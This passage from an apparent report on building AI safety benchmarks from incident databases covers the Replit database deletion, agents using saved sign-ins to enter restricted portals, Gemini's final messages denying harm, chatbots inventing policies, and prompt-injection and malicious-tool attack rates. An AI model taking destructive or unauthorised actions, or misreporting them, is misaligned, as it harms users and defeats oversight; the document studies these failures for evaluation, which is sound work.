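The OECD runs a largely automatic monitor, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. In early December 2026 the OECD listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards. Hazards can be quite remote from any failure. For example, one recent entry concerns warnings that advanced AI could cause a global collapse in asset values. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of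 Generative AI*, left the monitor out of their study of 499 incidents because of its automatic curation and broad definition.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller and more detailed collection. It has 487 records of failures and demonstrated weaknesses in AI agents and other autonomous systems, made public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a link, a supporting quotation, and labels for what the system did, whether an attacker was involved and whether anybody was harmed.

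Some laws also require developers to report incidents. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2025, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These reports go to officials rather than to a public database, so outside benchmark makers may never see them. When a law makes reports public, it also affects which events are recorded. Kumar and colleagues note that a public database of security breaches carries a warning about this kind of skew.

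### From a report to a family of tests

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, after the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, turned this and 95 other incidents into repeatable tests, using AI agents for most of the searching, checking and building.

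Each report was first compared with the most detailed source that could be found, such as a company's own investigation. Of 253 incidents, 168 matched their sources and 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Two conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

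Evaluators also have to merge reports of the same event, or a widely covered failure will look like many failures. Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates to reach 487 records. They set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve supporting evidence.

The evaluator then records how the harm happened. "Agent deletes database" could result from a careless model, a misunderstood request or excessive access, and each cause needs a different test. In the Replit case, according to the report, the cause was that the agent's development work and the live site used the same database. An agent that ran the project's tests to check its own work could therefore wipe live data.

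Once the evaluator understands how the failure happened, they can look for existing items that test for it. An item that checks whether an agent refuses to destroy a database would not count, because the danger in this case comes from an ordinary step of a legitimate task. If no item matches, the suite has a coverage gap.

Filling that cell takes several varied cases, because the result of a single reconstruction depends heavily on details that the incident report leaves out. Wang and colleagues had a second AI model rebuild 11 incidents from the written records without seeing the first reconstructions. Only 6 of the 11 pairs agreed on whether the harm recurred. The cases could keep the same mechanism while varying the software, the wording of the request, the language and the kind of data at risk.

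Variants that differ only in wording are easy to produce. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, gave a language model the descriptions of 13 education incidents and had it write five harmful requests for each. Three versions of Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta, caught only 48–51% of the 65 requests. The standard error is about 6 points if the requests are independent, but about 14 if the five from each incident succeed or fail together. Of the 65 requests, 37 involved cheating, which a filter designed to catch dangerous content might reasonably let through. How to interpret the result therefore depends on whether schools want this filter to block cheating.

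Each case also needs a matched control, the same task with only the hazard removed. In the Replit control, the project's tests use a temporary database. If agents lose data in the original version but not in the control, the shared database is the likely cause. The evaluator should also check that agents complete the control task, since an agent that refuses all work would never delete anything.

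Benchmark designers should score harm from the final state of the files, accounts or messages, because agents often misreport what they did. In the replications, the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

Finally, the evaluator keeps some cases in each family hidden, because public incidents can enter a model's training data and developers can train directly on published tests. When Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each replication, the models named the right incident for only 12 of 108, but developers could still train on the cases after publication. If a later model does much better on the public cases than on the hidden ones, it has probably learned the public cases rather than how to avoid the hazard. New incidents can supply cases for later versions of the suite, although developers may disclose less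 once their reports become tests.

### The registry compared with an attack benchmark

Kumar and colleagues used their registry to look for gaps in InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark for agents. They sorted the 487 records by how each event became public, and separately noted whether a real person or organisation suffered a consequence.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with realised harm |
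|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

InjecAgent tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. It pairs each of 17 tools that a user might ask for with each of 62 attacks, giving 1,054 cases. Every case involves an attacker, so none tests the mechanism behind the 92 safety failures, in which agents ran destructive commands or published something without being asked.

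InjecAgent's cases also cover a narrow range of settings. The registry has 12 categories for the part of a system where a failure occurs. InjecAgent has 434 cases that resemble enterprise assistants, 434 that resemble browser agents and 186 that resemble coding agents. It has none for the other nine categories, which include consumer chatbots, memory stores and systems of several agents. This mapping somewhat overstates the range, because every case runs in the same generic test program. Under a strict classification, all 1,054 cases belong to one category, agent frameworks.

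The figure of 92 overstates the gap for language-model agents. By the registry's breakdown of system types, only 38 of these failures involved a generative system that acted by itself, and 34 of those caused realised harm. Another 44 involved autonomous physical machines without generative AI, and in the remaining ten, something other than the agent acted. We could not expect a software benchmark to cover most of the other 54.

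InjecAgent was not designed to test accidents, so the omission limits what its score means but is not a defect in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues list several benchmarks that do test agents that cause harm while carrying out harmless requests, including OverEager-Gen and BLIND-ACT. The comparison shows that a good InjecAgent score is not evidence of safety when there is no attacker, but it does not show that the whole field lacks such tests. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells agent-security products, but the missing cases are easy to verify from InjecAgent's design.

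### Incidents repeated as experiments

A registry can show that a mechanism has no test, but not whether current models would still fail such a test. To find out, Wang and colleagues built 108 offline replications of their 96 incidents, nearly all with controls. They ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek three times in each condition. Depending on the model, agents caused the reported harm in 18–33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions.

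In the Replit replication, the models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. Another replication is based on a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent accessed Australian government health portals. Agents used a saved sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions and in none of 30 control sessions.

Wang and colleagues report reproducing the harm in 89% of the replications, but this includes later attempts with older models and revised versions. In the main runs, the five main models caused harm in only 57 of the 108 replications (53%), and the difference from the control was statistically significant in 32. Older or weaker models reproduced the harm in another 23 without any changes. Those 23 are poor candidates for a test meant to distinguish current models, although they could still detect an old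 weakness returning.

Existing tests may miss so much because real incidents differ from the attacks researchers demonstrate. Of 72 incidents that caused harm in actual use, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections, whereas 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on products were prompt injections. A benchmark maker who relies on published demonstrations will therefore mostly test what security researchers look for. Filters that search for injected instructions also can't stop accidents, because accidents involve no such instructions.

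The replications do not justify dropping attack tests, however. Harm rates varied greatly between kinds of attack, as well as between attacks and accidents.

| Cause of the reported harm | Replications | Harm rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in content the agent reads | 43 | 0–28% |
| Malicious or altered tool or package | 13 | 49–73% |
| High-impact action without a limit or confirmation | 19 | 29–44% |
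| Action on the wrong file, account or amount | 10 | 17–21% |
| All causes | 108 | 18–33% |

Known prompt injections have become much less effective. In 12 replications of public exploits against shipped products, five models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. Malicious tools remained very effective, so a suite that tested only hidden instructions would make these models look safer than they are.

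These percentages describe the chosen replications, not how often products fail. Wang and colleagues also ran two commercial coding products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, on ten replications of destructive actions, three times each. Both products repeated one incident every time, deleting photographs after copying only empty placeholders for them. They caused no harm in the other nine, and in the Replit case both asked for permission first. Three runs per incident could easily miss an occasional failure, but the results show how much the software and the choice of incidents can affect the average.

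### Failures in conversations and around children

Incident reports can also test safeguards. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents and found 68 with enough of the original conversation to reproduce. They made a copy of each conversation with the AI system's replies corrected, then ran ten moderation systems on the originals and the corrected copies.

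OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 8 of the 68 harmful conversations and none of the corrected ones. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety flagged 33 harmful conversations and 1 corrected one. LLM Guard, which combines several detectors, flagged 52 harmful conversations but also 35 corrected ones, so a company using it would get many false alarms. The published false-positive rates are misleading because they give the share of flagged conversations that were safe (40% for LLM Guard) rather than the share of safe conversations that were flagged (51%).

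Many of the missed failures were false statements or promises that a company's chatbot had no authority to make. A filter for hate or violence isn't designed to flag a polite but invented refund policy. OpenAI's GPT-4o did much better as a moderator, flagging 61 harmful conversations and 5 corrected ones. However, Le Jeune and colleagues had given it hazard categories based on the same incidents, and GPT-4o had also drafted the corrected replies, so it might do worse on new failures.

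The corrected conversations are also imperfect controls. For systems that judge one message at a time, the researchers generally checked both the user's and the AI system's messages in the harmful set, but only the AI system's messages in the corrected set. A filter that reacted to an alarming question would therefore get credit for detecting the bad reply, but no penalty when the reply was good.

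A set of prompts is the wrong kind of test for some incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assigned a main cause to each of 1,331 reported incidents involving children. Failures in how people or organisations deployed, designed or governed the system accounted for 779 (59%), misuse for 297 (22%), faults in the model's behaviour for 196 (15%), and privacy and data handling for the remaining 59.

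In one of these incidents, a 14-year-old formed a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot over several months and died by suicide. Jiao and colleagues point out that every reply in such a relationship could pass a safety check while the conversation as a whole does serious harm. A test for this would simulate many sessions and score the whole exchange, including whether the system responds to signs of crisis.

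In another case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. More test images might reduce such mistakes, but they would not reveal that police could act on an alert without anyone confirming it. An evaluator would have to test the school's procedure along with the detector.

Jiao and colleagues argue from the causes of the incidents that testing a model alone is not enough. Despite the study's title, they did not run any benchmarks or check whether the systems had passed any. The percentages are also uncertain, because coders had to choose one main cause even when several contributed, and their agreement on the main cause was only moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect). The conversation and school cases are better evidence because they show specifically what a test of single outputs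 leaves out.

Incident databases do not always add new categories. When Kong compared 90 incidents involving children with published expert guidelines, most fell into categories the guidelines already contained, so the reports mainly supplied realistic examples.

### Why report counts cannot set test weights

It may seem natural to give each kind of failure a weight in proportion to its number of reports. But that number is roughly the product of three quantities:

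reports = number of uses × failure rate × share of failures that reach the database.

The number of reports in a public incident database depends on how often people use a system, how often it fails and what share of its failures are reported. Suppose a database has 40 reports of coding agents deleting files and 4 of medical assistants recommending a dangerous dose. If there were 4 million coding sessions and 40,000 medical ones, and the same share of failures was reported for both, the medical assistants failed ten times as often per session. An evaluator who looked only at the reports would see ten times as many failures by coding agents.

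The share of incidents that reaches a database varies widely. Damage to the company's reputation was the main business harm in almost 90% of the failures in *RealHarm*, and Le Jeune and colleagues say their reliance on public reports probably influenced this figure. Embarrassing conversations make news, but companies can often settle billing errors privately.

Sudden events are easier to report than gradual ones. AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public, and Li and colleagues explain that harms that build up over months or years therefore seldom appear. A database can contain many reports of fake images and few of people slowly losing a skill because they rely on AI, regardless of which is more common.

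Editors' choices also affect the count. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed election deepfakes there and searched older local coverage. The search added neglected incidents to the record, but Kosovo's tenth of the new entries doesn't measure its share of the world's AI incidents. Similar searches in other countries might have found just as many.

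Language affects the record in a similar way. Kumar and colleagues searched in English and relied on English summaries for some events reported in other languages. They did not record the language or country of each event, so the resulting skew cannot be measured from the registry. An evaluator should not treat the absence of reports in Swahili as evidence that systems work well in Swahili.

A few publishers can dominate even a carefully checked collection. Among the 336 registry records in which a generative system acted, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. One security research site supplied 75 of these records, none with realised harm, and removing them raises the share to 31%. Removing the ten largest sources raises it to 40%, or 67 of 166 records. The full registry's share is 38% because it also includes physical machines and events in which the agent did not act. These figures do not estimate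 how often agents cause harm, since the registry does not count sessions in which nothing went wrong.

OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides media reports into 14 themes and finds that, over time, the share of coverage rose for some, fell for others and fluctuated for the rest. Weighting benchmark tests by last year's headlines would therefore partly reflect journalists' interests.

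OWASP, a software security organisation, publishes a list of the ten most important risks in applications built on language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared experts' rankings with a ranking based on 6,639 labelled incidents and found weak agreement. The weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with no agreement beyond chance.

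Experts ranked prompt injection first, but it came twelfth in the incident ranking. Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies actively defend against it, so there are fewer successful attacks to report. If so, dropping the tests because reports are rare could weaken those defences. Experts ranked persistent memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts information an agent stores for later use, fourth. It came sixteenth in the incident ranking, probably because the threat is too new to have produced many public reports.

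The incident ranking also has errors. Three language models assigned the labels, and in one category only 13% of the labels were correct. Lambros and Wilson tried to correct for such errors, but the rank of many categories could still fall anywhere in a range of ten or more places. OWASP's final list gives the experts' votes 75% of the weight and the incident data 25%. This split is a judgement, and the data do not show that it is the right one.

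### Estimating incidents that nobody recorded

Ecologists use overlap between samples to estimate the size of an animal population, a method known as capture-recapture. The same calculation can be applied to two incident databases. Suppose database A lists 100 incidents, database B lists 80, and 40 appear in both. Together they contain 140 different incidents. B has found 40% of the incidents in A, so if it has found 40% of all incidents, its 80 entries imply a total of 200:

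estimated total = (100 × 80) / 40 = 200.

The estimate would therefore be 60 unrecorded incidents. It assumes that the two databases find incidents independently, so that an incident in A is no more or less likely than any other to be in B. Publicity breaks this assumption, because both databases are likely to include widely reported incidents and miss obscure ones.

For example, the true total could be 400, made up of 80 widely publicised incidents and 320 obscure ones. Database A might record 75% of the publicised incidents and 12.5% of the obscure ones, while B records 60% and 10%. Within each group, an incident is equally likely to be in B whether or not it is in A.

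| Incidents | True total | Listed in A | Listed in B | Listed in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely publicised | 80 | 60 | 48 | 36 |
| Obscure | 320 | 40 | 32 | 4 |
| All | 400 | 100 | 80 | 40 |

The bottom row has the same overlap as before, so the estimate is still 200, half the true total. Shared publicity increases the overlap, which makes the databases look more complete than they are. Applying the formula to each group separately would give the correct totals of 80 and 320, but an evaluator would need to know how much publicity each incident had received. Even that would not help with incidents that had no chance of becoming public, such as a failure a company notices and keeps secret.

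Other problems can make the estimate too high. If the evaluator fails to match ten of the shared incidents, the apparent overlap falls to 30 and the estimate rises to 267. Two databases that specialise in different countries would also have little overlap, even if each was nearly complete for its own region. The figure of 200 is therefore a safe minimum only if the matching is accurate and the databases don't tend to cover different incidents.

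The agent registry's 115 merged duplicates cannot show how many events remained undisclosed or undiscovered, as Kumar and colleagues state. The registry uses 17 kinds of source, which overlap and were not random samples, and some draw on the same original disclosures.

A single well-documented report can justify a new test. The Replit incident, for example, shows that a suite needs a case in which routine work can destroy live data. To decide how much weight to give that case, an evaluator needs to know how often agents work with shared databases and how often they fail there. Finding out would take usage records and a random sample of sessions, including those where nothing went wrong.

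## How to spend an evaluation budget across many categories

Audits and incident reports can reveal far more gaps than an evaluation budget can cover. A benchmark with 20 capabilities, 50 languages and four modalities has 4,000 cells, one for each combination. With 100 items in a cell, the standard error of its score is at most 5 points, which is enough to tell a weak cell from a strong one. Filling every cell this way would take 400,000 items.

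### What tests cost

Short written questions are cheap to run, but agent tasks are long and can use a lot of computing. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Each run was one attempt at one task and cost $1.84 on average. At that price, one attempt at each of 400,000 items would cost about $740,000 per system, plus the cost of writing the items.

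| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One language model on 42 scenarios | $85–$10,926 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent on 50 software repairs | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent on 165 general assistant tasks | $8–$2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent in 75 machine learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent replicating 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

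HAL ran each agent only once per task, and agents are often inconsistent. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, success can drop from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent has to succeed on all eight attempts. Running each agent eight times per task would raise HAL's cost to about $320,000.

These figures depend heavily on the model and on the software that connects it to its tools. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. Published costs can also be wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) recalculated HAL's costs from its records and found that one run published at $489 came to $42. The two calculations differed in how they treated stored text, which providers discount.

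In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier reports that the price of a fixed level of performance also falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. But the newest models do better with more computing, so Cottier expects thorough tests of them to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year.

### Limits on computing per task

Evaluators often save money by limiting how many tokens (pieces of text) an agent can use. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. In the institute's own set of short cybersecurity tasks, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens.

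AISI also estimated the longest cybersecurity tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. An hour-long task needs about a thousand times as many tokens as a minute-long one, so a token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. This has much the same effect as deleting them from the suite.

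More compute does not raise scores on every benchmark. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual compute budget. In cybersecurity, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised scores on Cybench, which tests attacks, but did not meaningfully improve them on BOTS v1, which tests defence. A suite that uses the same budget throughout can therefore seriously understate an agent's ability in some categories while measuring it accurately in others.

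A high token limit on every task can use up much of an evaluation budget, because an agent may reach the limit on each task it fails. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks finish after 1 million tokens each and the other 40 reach a limit of 2.5 million, for a total of 160 million tokens. Raising the limit to 50 million for all 40 unfinished tasks could bring the total to 2,060 million. Raising it for only ten of them, chosen at random, would bring the total to at most 635 million and still give a rough estimate of how many of the others the agent could finish. AISI recommends reporting scores at several limits, especially if scores are still rising at the highest one.

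### Dividing items between groups

Suppose an evaluator can run a fixed number of items and wants the most precise overall score. Let *w* be a group's weight in that score, σ the standard deviation of its item scores and *n* its number of items. The variance of the overall score is the sum of *w*²σ²/*n* over all groups. Adding one item to a group lowers the variance by about *w*²σ²/*n*². If this reduction is larger in one group than in another, moving an item from the second group to the first lowers the overall variance. The variance is lowest when the reduction is equal across groups, which means *n* is proportional to *w* × σ.

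Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. *TS-Neyman* (2026) gives the same rule, weighting each group by its size. For items marked right or wrong, σ is the square root of *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the model's accuracy.

In the earlier example, a model scores 90% in English and 50% in other languages, and each group has half the weight. The standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5, so the overall score is most precise when 1,000 items are split 3 to 5, with 375 in English and 625 in other languages. If the evaluator instead wants both group scores to be equally precise, σ²/*n* must be the same in each group. The numbers of items are then proportional to 0.09 and 0.25, which gives about 265 and 735.

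| English items | Other items | Standard error, English | Standard error, other | Standard error, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 1.0 points | 5.0 points | 2.55 points |
| 500 | 500 | 1.3 points | 2.2 points | 1.30 points |
| 375 | 625 | 1.5 points | 2.0 points | 1.26 points |
| 265 | 735 | 1.8 points | 1.8 points | 1.30 points |

Most of the improvement comes from abandoning the 900–100 split, and an equal split is almost as good as the optimum. This is typical because σ is between 0.3 and 0.5 for accuracies between 10% and 90%, so the best split between two groups of equal weight is never more uneven than 5 to 3. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) measured the gain on language models, after grouping questions by how uncertain another model was about the answers. Compared with simple random sampling, an equal split across groups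 reduced the mean squared error by 9%, and an approximate Neyman allocation reduced it by 16%.

Weights and costs can matter much more than σ. If items in different groups cost different amounts, the same reasoning applies to each extra dollar, and *n* becomes proportional to *w*σ/√*c*, where *c* is the cost of an item. For example, if a spoken Swahili item costs nine times as much as a written English one, the evaluator should buy a third as many Swahili items, other things being equal.

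The evaluator has to estimate σ from a pilot. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) starts with ten items in each group and uses the results to divide the rest of the budget. If a model got all ten right, the estimated σ would be zero, and the group might receive no more items even though the model's true accuracy on it could be 80%. The method therefore adds half a correct answer and half a wrong one to each group's pilot results, which gives a σ of about 0.21 in this case.

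The formula gives rare cells too few items. In a suite of 40,000 items weighted by use, a cell with 0.01% of the use would get about four, which is not enough to measure performance reliably. Evaluators who want to find weak cells can first give every cell a minimum number of items and then use the formula to allocate the rest.

### New cells, more items or repeated runs

Extra money can also pay for repeated runs of the same items. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) separates two sources of chance error. One is variation between problems in how likely the model is to solve them, and the other is variation between runs on the same problem. With *N* problems and *R* runs of each,

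variance of the score = (variance between problems + average variance within a problem / *R*) / *N*.

Repeating the same problems reduces only the error from variation within problems, while adding new problems also reduces the error from variation between them. Suppose a model scores 50%, with a variance of 0.15 between problems and 0.10 within them. One run of 100 problems has a standard error of 5.0 points. Eight runs of those problems reduce it to 4.0, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 3.9. Running 800 different problems once reduces it to 1.8.

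Repeating runs becomes worthwhile when problems are expensive to write. For a given total cost, the variance is lowest when *R*, the number of runs per problem, equals the square root of [(writing cost × variance within problems) / (running cost × variance between problems)]. If a problem costs $50 to write and $2 per run, the best *R* in this example is about four. Repeats are also necessary for measuring consistency, as on τ-bench.

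New items help less if they closely resemble old ones. GSM-Symbolic is a mathematics test that creates many problems from each template by changing names and numbers. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between results on problems from the same template. Doubling the number of problems per template from five to ten reduced the standard error by only about 2%, so the money would be better spent on new templates. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance on MMLU. For that benchmark, the best plan was to use all the available items first and then vary the wording of the prompts.

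The first few items in an empty cell are often more useful than the same number added elsewhere. Suppose a cell has 5% of the total weight, and the evaluator can predict its score from similar cells with a typical error of 20 points. The prediction adds 1 point of error to the overall score. If the rest of the suite has 1,000 items and contributes 1.2 points of error, the combined error is about 1.56 points. Adding ten items to the empty cell reduces it to 1.35, while adding them to the other cells makes almost no difference. Items in the empty cell are also the only ones that can detect progress confined to that cell.

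It may still be too expensive to fill every cell. Rotating the modality, as described in the section on languages and modalities, leaves 1,000 of the grid's 4,000 cells to fill. Testing a random 50 of the other 3,000 would show how accurately results from the 1,000 predict the rest. If the predictions fail for a particular kind of cell, such as speech in languages with little training data, the evaluator should test more cells of that kind. Cells where a failure could do serious harm are worth testing directly even if the predictions are usually accurate.

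### Sharing items among test runs

Matrix sampling gives each test run a different part of a large collection of items. Suppose a developer tests ten successive versions of a model and can run 4,000 items on each. The developer writes ten items for each of the 4,000 cells, divides them into ten blocks, each containing one item per cell, and tests each version on a different block. Each version's overall score has a standard error of at most about 0.8 points. After ten versions, each cell has results on ten different items, instead of the ten results on a single item it would have if every version took the same block.

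The developer cannot use this design to judge one version in one cell, because that combination has only one item. Comparisons between versions are also less precise, because one block may be harder than another. The developer can correct for this by including some common items in every block. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) studies similar designs, in which each system takes only 15%, 30% or 45% of the items and a statistical model predicts the missing results. It requires at least three results for every system and every item, because with fewer it is hard to distinguish a weak system from a hard item.

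Matrix sampling saves running costs, not writing costs, so it is most useful for agent tasks and for items that already exist.

### Choosing items during the test

In adaptive testing, the evaluator uses the results so far to decide what to test next. One common method estimates the model's ability after each answer and then picks the item that would improve the estimate most, usually one the model has about an even chance of solving. Other methods keep testing until a score is precise enough. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on more efficient evaluation and describes several drawbacks. Testing in stages takes longer, different models get different items, and the selected items may no longer represent the full benchmark. Early stopping also saves little when two models have similar scores.

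Adaptive testing can help with coverage if the evaluator uses it to search for weak cells. Suppose a system is 80% accurate in 3,800 of the 4,000 cells and 10% accurate in the other 200. The evaluator tests ten items in every cell and flags any cell with five or fewer correct answers. This flags nearly all the weak cells, along with about 125 of the others. Testing 100 new items in each of these 325 cells brings the total to 72,500 items, less than a fifth of the 400,000 needed to test 100 items in every cell. The method depends on the weakness being severe, because the first stage would miss a cell with 60% accuracy almost two thirds of the time.

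Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, reached a similar conclusion about tests in which people choose the better of two models' answers. A two-stage search helps if most of the difference between the models is in a few kinds of prompt. If the difference is spread across all kinds, no method does substantially better than dividing judgments in proportion to how common each kind is. Chatbot Arena data mostly fit the second case. Lee also estimates that detecting a 56% preference for one model takes about 731 judgments, so comparing two such models separately in each of 4,000 cells would take almost 3 million.

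Successive halving is an adaptive method for choosing between systems. The evaluator spends the same amount on every candidate, drops the worse half and repeats with the rest. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated it on 34 agent runs and 48 SWE-bench tasks from HAL. It reached their target at 6.6% of the cost of testing everything, assuming the evaluator knew in advance what each task would cost.

The target was fairly easy, however. The method had to succeed 80% of the time, and success meant choosing an affordable agent whose score was not significantly below that of the best affordable one. With only 48 tasks, even an agent 14.6 points behind the leader could qualify. On the science benchmark SciCode, no two agents differed significantly, so any affordable choice would have counted as a success. Successive halving also produces few results for the systems it eliminates, so although it is useful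 to a buyer, it is not useful to someone mapping where each system fails.

### Small subsets that keep the ranking

Many researchers have tried to shorten existing benchmarks without changing how models rank. The best-known early results are for tests with fixed questions. Work on HELM from 2023 cut the computation it needs by a factor of 100 to 200 with nearly the same ranking, and *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) estimated MMLU scores from 100 of about 14,000 questions with an error of about 2%. These results came from earlier models and much simpler tasks. Ling and colleagues found no reduction that is safe for every benchmark, and simple random sampling can do as well as more complex methods when new models differ greatly from old ones.

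Agent benchmarks are harder to shorten. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) kept only tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44–70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks, and the rankings remained similar. Predictions of the agents' scores were much less reliable, and Ndzomga advises against using the method for claims about absolute capability. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, needed 50 of 295 tasks to preserve the rankings on OSWorld, but 52 of 63 on OSWorld2.

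A subset of a benchmark can preserve the ranking of models and still omit entire categories. Suppose a suite of 10,000 items has 20 in spoken Swahili. A model that fails all 20 loses at most 0.2 percentage points overall, which will rarely change its rank, so a method that selects items only to preserve the ranking can usually drop all of them. Even a random sample of 5% of the suite has a 36% chance of including none.

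Selecting items by difficulty makes this worse. An item that every model fails cannot help rank them, but it may show a serious gap in their abilities. Ndzomga's method worked largely because it left out the hardest tasks. Items that every model passes are also useless for ranking, although they can show when a later version loses an ability.

*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (Kang and Lee, 2026) shows that a small test suite can rank models well while leaving out most categories of capability. It reduces 386,324 items from 43 image benchmarks to 9,377, and only five of the original 18 categories remain. The smaller suite's ranking of 30 models had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking on the full set, after the removal of items that were too easy or needed no image. When Kang and Lee built the subset with half of the models and tested it on the other half,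 the correlation was 0.89.

Ok and colleagues recognised that their method tends to remove items most models fail, and they released a separate set of 1,653 hard items. Each of these has an average score of at least 10%, so this set also leaves out items no model can do.

Safety tests are especially likely to be cut because nearly every system passes them. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), at least 95% of the tested systems passed each of 28 tasks, 26 of which concerned resisting unsafe pressure or reporting misconduct. The paper suggests replacing such tasks in a later version, which would preserve coverage if the new ones test the same behaviour. Deleting the tasks without replacing them would remove much of the evidence about whether future systems still behave safely.

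The same project's developers built a shorter suite with five tasks from each of eight categories. These 40 tasks gave nearly the same ranking as the full set (rank correlation 0.99) with 17% of the runs. They found that almost any balanced subset of that size would have kept most of the order. Requiring a minimum number of tasks per category may therefore reduce ranking accuracy only slightly, at least with eight categories.

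### How much of an agent benchmark is enough

*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) tested partial runs against a stricter standard that included coverage. It took complete results from public agent benchmarks, revealed them a few tasks at a time in random orders, and checked whether each partial result ranked two agents the same way as the full result.

A partial run counted as sufficient if at most 5% of the comparisons were wrong in each direction, at most 5% reached a conclusion without enough tasks from every group (such as each software project in SWE-bench), and at most 25% remained undecided.

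| Benchmark | Smallest sufficient share of tasks |
|---|---|
| AppWorld (tasks in simulated apps) | 15% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repair) | Not reached at 95% |

Undecided comparisons were the main obstacle on SWE-bench. With a quarter of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, the method made few mistakes but left 94% of comparisons undecided, so the error rate alone would have made the partial run look excellent. The number of tasks needed also depends on how large a difference matters. On SWE-bench Lite, 35% of the tasks were enough to decide whether one agent led another by more than 10 points.

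When Huang drew a simple random sample of a quarter of the tasks from AppWorld or SWE-bench Lite, it failed the coverage condition 99.96% of the time because it had too few tasks from at least one group. This figure overstates the risk of poor coverage, because the condition required each group to appear nearly in proportion to its size, and a sample could fail by a single task. Allowing one task fewer per group made 75% of SWE-bench Lite sufficient.

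Choosing the cheapest tasks first was a more serious mistake. On τ-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks took only 11.5% of the full cost, but it never met the coverage condition and missed four of the five cases in which one agent really led another by more than 5 points. These cases come from only four agents, so the exact error rate means little. But on any benchmark where cheap tasks come mostly from certain cells, a sample of the cheapest tasks leaves out the other cells.

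Huang also tried giving each group its minimum and dividing the remaining tasks by Neyman's rule. With this split, 75% of SWE-bench Lite was enough to decide which agent was better, without relaxing the coverage condition. But the calculation used variances from the completed results, and an evaluator would have to estimate these from a pilot or earlier tests.

### Tools that multiply the categories

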